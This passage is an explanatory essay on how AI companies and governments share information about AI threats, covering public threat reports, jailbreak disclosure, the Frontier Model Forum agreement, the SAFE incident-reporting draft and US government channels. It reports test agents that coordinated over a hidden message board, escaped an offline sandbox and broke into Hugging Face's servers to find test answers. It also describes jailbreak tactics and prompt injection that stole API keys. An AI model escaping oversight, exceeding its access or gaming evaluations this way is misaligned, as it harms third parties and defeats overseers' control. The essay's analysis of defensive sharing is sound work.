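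The 2015 Act would protect only some of this sharing. The September report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Of these, only hacking clearly fits the Act's definition, though some fraud and surveillance also involve breaking into computers. If a user asked a model for help with a biological weapon, the developer probably couldn't rely on the Act to warn its competitors, because the threat is to people rather than to a computer system. Yet that warning might matter far more than one about malware.

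### What the public threat reports gave defenders

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company believes the group works for the Chinese state. The group succeeded against a handful of its targets. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying organizations. Its November report describes six phases of the attack and estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it doesn't include any IP addresses, domain names or file hashes.

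Security specialists quickly complained about the report. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Another critic, quoted by the news site The Stack, had expected domain names, hashes and a list of the attackers' tools. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had included indicators in its report on a suspected AI-assisted group a month earlier.

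Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to organizations it had sharing agreements with, but hadn't wanted to publish them. This was probably the better choice for IP addresses, because the public report came out two months after Anthropic detected the attack, and the attackers had probably abandoned many of their addresses by then. Hashes might not have helped much either, because the attackers mostly used open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use.

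The critics still had a reasonable objection. Without indicators, the bed maker, which has no agreement with Anthropic, couldn't search its past logs for signs of the same group. Indicators would also have let outsiders check parts of Anthropic's account, which matters when a company publishes striking claims about what its own product can do.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is much more useful to a stranger. Several cases list indicators, including the attackers' IP addresses and the places where they sent stolen data. The report names the Russian group's malware and gives a domain that a criminal had registered to imitate the French police. It also explains the attackers' routines step by step. But it covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so some of the indicators were probably months old.

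Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 8, 2026) shows why a good description of an attack can be more useful than a list of addresses. In one case, summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, an attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up AI agents there, using a coding chatbot and some written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate, and other companies that blocked those addresses would have blocked the victim. A description of the method would be more useful to those companies because they could, for instance, check whether their own cloud servers had started scanning other networks.

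Google can see some attacks from both the attacker's and the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in May that it draws on misuse of Google's Gemini model and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A developer without such a business has to get the victim's side from someone else. Google's November 16 report came out ten weeks after its September one, which is too long to wait to share most IP addresses.

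### Prompts that defeat safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block them, but some prompts get around both. In the November 2025 case, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies testing clients' defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless by itself.

This description alerts other developers but reveals little, because it omits the attackers' exact words. The full prompts would be more useful, since a developer could run them against its own model within minutes and see whether they worked. But anyone else who obtained them could do the same. CyberScoop reports that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wanted Anthropic to publish specifics such as prompts and code samples so that defenders could learn from them. Publishing some prompts would also have given attackers a working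 tool.

Software companies have a routine for disclosing flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker fixes it, and then they publish the details. In July 2026 OpenAI reported flaws in a program called Artifactory to its maker, JFrog. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog listed eight of them in the release notes for a new version. Any Artifactory user could install the update.

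An attack prompt may work on models from several developers, so no single company can fix the problem. A developer can train its model to refuse one version of an attack, but the model may still comply when the same attack is reworded. If people can download the model, the developer can't change the copies they already have, so nobody can say when it has become safe to publish the prompt.

When a prompt gets past their safeguards, developers could publish a description of the technique and send the exact wording only to companies that can test it. Even this takes some trust, since the sender is showing competitors that its safeguards failed and may have found the prompt in a customer's private conversation. A deployer that finds such a prompt in its own product risks less by telling the developer, which can fix the problem for all its customers.

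Recipients may also have trouble using what they get. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use commercial AI models to analyze the logs of a July 2026 break-in. The models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked its requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. A small company that received a collection of dangerous prompts might be blocked by the same filters and have no alternative ready.

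The Act covers ways of defeating a security control, but a model's refusal isn't always a security control. The Act almost certainly covers a prompt that gets a company's AI agent to reveal customers' passwords, but probably not one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, since no computer system is at risk. The role-play in the 2025 case defeated Anthropic's safeguards, but the systems in danger belonged to other organizations. The Act probably covers it because it was part of a method for attacking those systems.

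### Traces of attacks on agents

When hidden text on the steel-price page tricked the bed maker's agent into emailing a customer list, the bed maker could see which files the agent had opened, what it was allowed to do and where the email went. From that, it could work out which permission to remove. The developer might have had a record of what the model read and how it responded. If it had also kept other customers' records, and its contracts allowed the search, it could have looked for the same text in them to find out how many other companies had the same problem.

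*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) argues that, for this reason, AI incident reports should come from many kinds of organization. Its example is the reporting of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife in the United States. Most reports come through one central system, but air traffic staff supply 7% of the total and add details to another 7% that others have already reported.

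Anthropic's September report includes a case in which speed mattered more than completeness. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which caused it to reveal the vendor's API keys. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using the same approach with small changes for each target. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

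A warning would have had to go out almost immediately to help most of the 30 companies. The exact instructions might not have matched the later attacks, because the group adapted them, but a single sentence would probably have been enough: "Attackers are using planted instructions to steal keys from automated testing systems." Any of the companies could then have removed the keys from its testing system that afternoon.

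The first victim may not have wanted to send that sentence, because doing so would have revealed that its testing system had access to valuable keys, including some from other companies. A deployer in this position may also worry that its customers will stop trusting its agents, and the developer has a similar worry about its model. If neither tells outsiders about the incident, other deployers will learn about the method only when someone uses it against them.

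The Act fits data about attacks on agents better than any other AI data. Hidden instructions exploit a weakness in a system to steal information, and it shouldn't matter that the weakness is in a model. The bed maker could share the web address, the method and a description of the stolen file. But a complete log of the agent's work would contain customers' names and unrelated emails, which the bed maker would have to remove before sharing it.

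### Agents that cause harm by themselves

An agent can also do harm when nobody has attacked it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that existing ways of reporting software flaws don't suit these cases (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). An agent may behave differently each time, so there may be "no signature to match and no fix to deploy." Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable thing to share, because an agent's failed attempts to get past a restriction never make the news.

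Public databases of AI incidents do little to fill this gap, because many depend on news coverage or submissions from the public. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is a typical entry. Its three-sentence, AI-written summary says that an agent exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing and reached internal data. Another company couldn't learn from it whose agent it was, why it attacked or how to prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim likewise complain that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

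Whether the Act applies depends on what the agent did. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves much the same traces as a human hacker, and both companies could probably share them under the Act. It's less clear whether the Act applies when an agent deletes its own company's database using permissions the company gave it, because nobody has gained unauthorized access. An agent that sends customers the wrong refunds has harmed the business but not the security of its systems, so the Act almost certainly doesn't apply.

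A near miss is also easy to overlook. If the bed maker's agent tries to open the payroll folder and fails, the log will contain a single line recording the denied access. Staff may conclude that the restriction worked and move on. They have no victim to notify and often no legal duty to report the attempt, and they may not realize that other companies' agents are doing the same thing.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

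In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the test to run without internet access. Agents running on these models found a way onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

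| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| June 27 | A security alert led to the agents' message board, but OpenAI let the test continue | On-call staff at OpenAI |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal copy of Artifactory. It made repairs and restarted the tests | OpenAI's security team, and JFrog, which OpenAI told about the flaw |
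| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the break-in that week, but didn't know whose agents were responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data | Neither company knew that OpenAI's models were involved |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert, found Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company again | Both companies |
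| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

The two companies made the connection with ordinary indicators. When OpenAI asked about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account that OpenAI's agents had used at another company.

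If OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared their findings on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped the agents two days earlier, before agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems on July 19. But OpenAI had no reason yet to suspect its own models, and Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then. Hugging Face's announcement also contained no indicators that OpenAI could have searched its logs for.

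OpenAI had an earlier chance to prevent the break-in without outside help. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in May. A sharing agreement with other developers wouldn't have fixed this, because a company can't pass on a warning that its own security leaders haven't received.

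If the team's observation had reached other developers in May, they could have checked their own tests for similar behavior, and at least two might have found some. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The public learned the details gradually. Hugging Face's first announcement listed what the attacker had reached and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's announcement on July 21 gave only an outline. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who wanted far more information so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know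 whether the agent in charge had been aware of the hacking. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at other services.

In late July Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline that other defenders could use straight away. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules it already offered. Elastic has a product to sell, but its work suggests that Krell's point doesn't apply to the whole incident. The agents' actions on Hugging Face's servers resembled a human break-in, and JFrog could patch the flaws in Artifactory.

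No patch could fix the agents' tendency to break out of the test. On August 26, five weeks after its first announcement, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary with extracts from the agents' written reasoning. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. This finding is especially useful to other developers, who can look for impossible tasks in their own tests and give agents an acceptable way to give up.

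OpenAI published all this despite some legal risk. Its outside lawyers had hired the security company CrowdStrike to help with the investigation, an arrangement that often produces no written report. The week the report came out, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The 2015 Act doesn't prevent such inquiries.

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. It was under no such pressure to disclose in May, when the agents had reached the internet but hadn't yet broken into Hugging Face.

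## Sharing arrangements run by AI companies

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), including OpenAI, signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. It would have let OpenAI warn its main competitors when one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reach the internet in May 2026. The agreement covers a few developers who compete with one another. NVIDIA and other companies proposed a second arrangement, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. SAFE would collect confidential reports from almost any organization that builds or runs AI agents.

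### What the Forum's members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to decide what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

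| Category | What it includes | A possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), data poisoning and other weaknesses | This wording gets our model to explain how to make a toxin |
| Threats | Attackers trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it, their methods and their indicators | Someone at these addresses is trying to steal our model |
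| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as hacking, weapons development or acting without human control | Our new model can break into a test network by itself |

The agreement focuses on serious risks to national security and public safety. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this brings together teams that work on the same problems and spares them a lot of irrelevant material. That seems sensible, because many AIS participants complained that they couldn't find what they needed. But this focus probably leaves out much of the fraud, surveillance and political manipulation that developers find on their own services.

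The definition of a threat is also narrower than it looks, because it covers attacks on AI models but not attacks that people carry out with them. It excludes, for example, a criminal's use of a chatbot to write the bed maker's "Revised invoice" email. In practice, members may share more than the definition covers. Before announcing the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's public reports on misuse.

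Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If Google receives a jailbreak from Anthropic, it can train its own model to resist the jailbreak, but it presumably can't quote the jailbreak in an advertisement comparing the two companies' products.

This limit will be hardest to enforce for capabilities of concern. A company that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do may change its own research plans, and it would be hard to prove that the shared information was the reason. Such information is also much more like a business plan than a malicious domain name is, so the reassurance antitrust authorities gave in 2014 about technical security data may not fully apply. The Forum says its legal and technical systems protect intellectual property and keep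 members within antitrust law, but it hasn't published the agreement or explained how those systems work.

Its executive director still seems to see some legal doubt. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public can obtain information that companies have volunteered to government agencies.

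### A first year without numbers

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

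The Forum gave no figures to support this. We don't know how many jailbreaks the six companies shared, whether one company supplied nearly all of them, or how long warnings took to arrive. The Forum also hasn't said how often members withheld information the agreement covered. With AIS, auditors could at least work out that very few participants contributed.

The Forum has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. It could still publish the number of warnings in each category, how many members sent at least one, and the typical delay between discovering a problem and sharing it. With six members, these figures might embarrass one of them, but they would not help an attacker.

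The summer's incidents give some reason to doubt that the channel worked well for agents. The agreement covers models that act without human control, so OpenAI could have used it to describe what its team saw in May. Neither the Forum nor OpenAI seems to have said whether it did. Anthropic and Meta reported hacking by their own models only after OpenAI's announcement in July, which suggests that no effective warning had reached them earlier.

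Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November the Forum went on to propose a severity scale for jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what a user can do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It resembles CVSS, which security staff use to score software flaws. A common scale would let a company send the worst cases first, and might also make it possible to publish meaningful totals.

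The Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers, and to explore exchanges with governments. In early September the Forum still listed the February update as its latest news, and it doesn't seem to have announced any new participants since. The case for adding some is strong, because an attacker whom all six members have banned can move to a seventh developer. But a larger group may share less, and the current members accuse some of the likely candidates of copying their models.

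### When competitors copy a model

The clearest public example of sharing through the Forum is about copying AI models. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and didn't suggest that all six members took part.

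The companies have an unusually direct reason to help each other. Suppose a copied model would take sales worth 10 from OpenAI and another 10 from Anthropic, and the copier can train it on either company's answers. If OpenAI bans the copier's accounts and tells nobody, the copier can move to Anthropic, and OpenAI still loses 10. If sharing the account details costs OpenAI 4 and stops the copying, OpenAI is 6 better off, even if Anthropic never shares anything in return. Banks help their competitors for much the same reason.

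AI companies have less reason to warn each other about fraudsters. If OpenAI bans someone who writes fake invoices and that person moves to Anthropic, the victims are companies like the bed maker, so OpenAI would lose almost nothing by not warning Anthropic.

The three companies also shared information despite the legal uncertainty. Someone who copies a model through ordinary accounts may break only the developer's terms of service, so the 2015 Act might not protect companies that share information about the copying. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". If the companies were worried about antitrust law, they evidently thought stopping the copying was worth the risk.

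This one case is weak evidence that AI companies share most readily when their own business is in danger, although that would fit what happened with banks and phishing take-down companies. The members signed the broader agreement a year earlier and say they have also shared material about biological and cyber risks. An exchange about a biological weapon would also be much less likely to reach the press than one about Chinese competitors.

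Business and safety concerns also overlap. Meserole argues that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so criminals can use the copy for attacks that the original's safeguards would block. This is a real danger, although the companies would want to stop the copying even if the copies were safe. The Forum could settle much of the question by publishing how quickly members share information about distillation compared with information about jailbreaks and biological misuse.

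### What SAFE would ask of its members

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by NVIDIA that promotes open AI models and security tools. The alliance launched in late July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026). A week later it had more than 120 members and published a draft of SAFE for comment. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the organizations that wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, hosts the project.

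Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- got into another organization's system, or exploited it, without permission
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission to do so

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an agent that attacked a real website because it believed it was in a simulation. Members would keep the agent's prompts, a record of its steps, the tools it used, and the identities, permissions and credentials it had.

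Suppose the bed maker joins SAFE. On Monday, December 7, it discovers that its purchasing agent found a password in an old email, logged in to a steel company's order system without permission and left a file of hospital contracts there. If every deadline runs from the day of discovery, the bed maker would have to do the following.

| Deadline | Date | What the bed maker does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | December 7 | Tells the steel company |
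| 72 hours | December 10 | Tells the hospitals that others may have seen their contracts |
| Four business days | December 11 | Sends SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | January 6 | Publishes a preliminary account |
| 90 days | March 7 | Gives an update on what it has fixed |

The 30-day deadline has exceptions. The draft makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A cautious lawyer could find a legal constraint in almost any incident, so these exceptions might greatly reduce what members publish.

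SAFE is much like what the Forum calls incident reporting, because a defined event starts a reporting deadline and the reports go to a central body. But that body would have no legal authority, and companies would choose whether to join. SAFE would look for failures that recur in many reports, then recommend changes. It could also publish detection rules, tests and recommended settings that others could use directly. For example, if ten companies reported agents that found passwords in old emails, SAFE could release a tool that searches a mailbox for passwords before an agent gets access.

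The timetable suits this kind of learning better than it suits responding to an attack in progress. When a criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, a report on the fourth business day would have warned almost none of them in time. The draft asks members to notify affected organizations sooner, but the next target usually isn't affected yet. SAFE would need a separate, faster alert that a company could send before it understood what had happened.

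### Evidence that could end up in court

Axios notes that SAFE wouldn't give companies formal legal protection for what they disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short critique from a technology company's newsletter, quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The steel company's lawyers could therefore ask the bed maker for the records it kept and its report to SAFE.

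The duty to keep records probably adds less risk than the duty to explain them. A US company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence anyway. But SAFE also asks for a written account within days, though many lawyers would advise the company not to write one. The 2015 Act might prevent lawsuits over some of the sharing, but not over what the agent did.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But joining an alliance or welcoming a draft commits a company to little. A better test of that willingness will come when a member has to report an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

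That test doesn't seem to have happened yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September, and there is no clear public sign that the alliance has adopted a final version or begun collecting reports.

The Alliance's membership now overlaps more with the Forum's. Amazon joined the Alliance on the day the Alliance proposed SAFE, and Microsoft contributes security software, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Both companies also belong to the Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have joined the Alliance.

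They have backed other projects instead. In late August, Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* described a separate appeal for a coordinated response to AI-enabled threats. A month later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Standards bodies don't necessarily collect incident reports, but if this one does, the largest developers would have even less reason to send theirs to SAFE.

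### How pilots report their mistakes

SAFE's founders compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US space agency NASA has run since the 1970s. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, explains how that system works in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once flew into restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought he had permission to enter. Nothing happened, but another pilot could easily have made the same mistake with another aircraft nearby.

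Accascina reported it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and protects the reporter's identity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, gives limited immunity to those who promptly report an accidental violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but anyone can read the lessons in a public database and in NASA's safety bulletins.

The evidence that the system works is weaker than its reputation suggests. TinyFish says the system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity, but doesn't give a source. If these figures are right, they show that aviation workers trust the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision warnings also improved. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a mistake is either, because it also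 rises when people become more willing to admit mistakes.

It is still reasonable to think the system helps. If hundreds of pilots report mishearing the same phrase, controllers can change it before it causes a crash, and no single pilot or airline would have seen the pattern.

NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its "flight recorder", because it can log everything the agent does. His comparison mixes up two parts of aviation safety. Investigators use flight recorders after a crash, while NASA mostly collects people's own accounts of smaller problems. SAFE would combine the two by asking companies to admit near misses voluntarily and to hand over detailed evidence about serious breaches. The protections in NASA's system were designed only for the smaller problems, so they would be a poor precedent for excusing a company whose agent had broken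 into a hospital.

### What aviation has and AI lacks

The most obvious difference is immunity. Justin Philip Flores, who commented on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would offer it to AI companies after a summer in which their models escaped from tests. Flores also points out that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft in the wrong place even if the pilot doesn't report it. Nobody outside an AI company can see most of what its agents do.

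This affects how much immunity is worth. Suppose a pilot's mistake carries a penalty of 100 and filing a report takes effort equivalent to 2. If controllers notice one in five such mistakes, a pilot who keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of 20, so it makes sense to report and get immunity. Now suppose outsiders notice only one in 1,000 of an AI company's near misses. With the same penalty and reporting effort, a company that keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of 0.1, so reporting wouldn't be worth the effort even with complete immunity. SAFE offers no immunity, so a report could also lead to the penalty.

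Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That would be useful, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to report their own failures.

Hiding the reporter's identity would also be harder than in aviation, because thousands of pilots could have misheard the same instruction, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An expert might recognize the developer from the way an agent writes or the tools it uses. SAFE could remove these details before publishing, but other companies may need them to reproduce the problem.

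Finally, pilots can file reports themselves, whereas SAFE is built around organizations. An engineer who sees an agent do something alarming may have to persuade a manager and a lawyer before anyone outside the company hears about it. A confidential channel for individual employees might have revealed the May warning at OpenAI, though the employees would need protection from both their employer and regulators.

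### Six developers or more than 120 organizations

The two arrangements differ most in whom they include.

| | FMF agreement | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Six companies know who will receive their information and how recipients may use it | Reports are confidential, but there is no independent body like NASA to hold them |
| Reach | Only the six members, so most deployers can't take part | Developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, but apparently not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
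| Reason to contribute | Warnings from the other five, and protection against shared threats such as copying | Lessons from others' failures, but no legal protection |
| Independence | An industry-supported nonprofit | The draft says no single vendor should control the findings; governments could only observe |

The six companies in the Forum are probably more willing to exchange dangerous details, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak. They can also act on them, since each can test its own models. But the bed maker can't tell them directly what went wrong when its agent ran on one of their models. It could report what it saw to SAFE, but without OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, SAFE would often lack the model developer's account of the incident.

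Free-riding could be a problem in both. The Cyber Threat Alliance makes members contribute a minimum amount, but the Forum has published no such rule. SAFE would instead require reports of particular events, which is fairer to small companies than a minimum because a deployer with no incidents would have nothing to report. But nobody could easily tell whether a silent member had no incidents or was hiding them. Victims would reveal some break-ins, as Hugging Face did, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to check for near misses that stayed inside a company.

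Neither arrangement is as independent as NASA. The Forum's members could agree to keep an embarrassing pattern private. SAFE promises broader governance, but companies that sell security products helped write it and stand to gain from some of its recommendations. The Alliance also campaigns for open models, which could make OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are closed, doubt its neutrality. The draft tries to reassure them by applying the same process to open and closed models.

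Accascina would give public-interest institutions a role in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, without letting them veto decisions or read confidential reports. He notes that companies and the US government set up a private system to manage internet names in 1998 and took almost 20 years to settle who should oversee it. He also proposes that SAFE publish its lessons by default. A company could correct mistakes and point out dangers in a draft, but couldn't decide alone whether it was safe to publish. Otherwise, a company could call an embarrassing finding dangerous, and the other members might accept this because they would want the same treatment later.

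## Government channels and compulsory reports for AI incidents

The Frontier Model Forum and SAFE depend on companies that choose to take part. Governments can also bring companies together, protect them when they share, or order them to report. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary channels for AI incidents, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require reports.

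### The plan for an AI center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, and would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry. A private organization that took the name AI-ISAC in October 2025 is separate from this plan.

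On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were weighing a couple of options and seeking the right balance between government and industry leadership. Andersen wanted to get the center right so that companies wouldn't feel they had to create "a separate, parallel group". The Forum's members already had their own agreement by then, and NVIDIA and its partners proposed SAFE six months later. The government doesn't seem to have announced a decision since.

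IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center for sharing threat information, doubts that AI needs a new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Existing centers already discuss AI threats and exchange information with one another through a national council. The government could already give them any intelligence it has about AI threats.

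This argument is convincing for attacks in which criminals use AI against ordinary companies. If someone writes the "Revised invoice" email with a chatbot, other suppliers still need the domain name and the attack method, and a center they already belong to can send both. The argument is less convincing for attacks on AI agents. A hospital center and a bank center might each hear about one hijacked agent without realizing that both agents ran on the same model. The model's developer could tell them, but only if it belonged to one of the centers or had some other way to reach them.

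IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention. A special AI group inside an existing ISAC might meet both concerns if the main developers joined.

### Gold Eagle and software flaws

The government has moved much faster on software flaws. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) explains that AI models have become so good at finding these flaws that defenders are rushing to fix them before attackers can exploit them. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, started in mid-July, and companies take part voluntarily.

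Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is supposed to coordinate developers' searches for software flaws so that they don't duplicate work. If two developers' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use to transfer files, Gold Eagle should check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and help get the patch to the hospitals. It was already taking in and ranking flaws when the White House announced it, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the members include developers of open-source models, though the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, didn't name them.

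Software flaws are probably the easiest AI-related findings to share. The flaw is usually in someone else's product, so the company that finds it has no failure of its own to admit. The remedy is also clear, because the program's maker can release a patch.

Most of the evidence that AI companies hold falls outside Gold Eagle's mandate. Gold Eagle could have handled the flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI's agents exploited on their way to Hugging Face. But its mandate doesn't cover the message board where the agents exchanged tips, the unsolvable test tasks they discussed there, or a list of accounts that a criminal used to write phishing emails. The hidden text on the steel-price page is a borderline case because it exploited a weakness in the bed maker's agent, but there may be no patch that would remove the weakness.

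### ANCHOR-CI and its disputed legal protection

A broader forum opened in the same month. Government officials and infrastructure companies had met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) for almost 20 years until the Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. Some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

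Its replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The department's founding notice, published in the Federal Register on July 1, 2026, allows councils for single infrastructure sectors, for problems that affect several sectors, for industries that don't fit into one sector, and for regions. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA employee, suggests AI threats as a subject for a cross-sector council. Cloud companies and data centers, which had no natural place in the old system, could also get their own council.

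Several people from the ISACs complain that the new system lacks the liability protection companies had under CIPAC. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health industry's center, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had "counted on the legal protections" when they discussed weaknesses candidly. WaterISAC makes the same complaint in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026).

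It isn't clear that CIPAC ever protected companies from lawsuits. In its frequently asked questions about the old council, CISA (2024) doesn't mention immunity from lawsuits, regulators or antitrust claims. The main legal benefit was an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which would otherwise have opened the meetings to the public. CISA warned that the public could still request the council's records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the government could withhold trade secrets and some other material. State officials also attended the meetings, and some states' open-records laws give infrastructure data no explicit protection.

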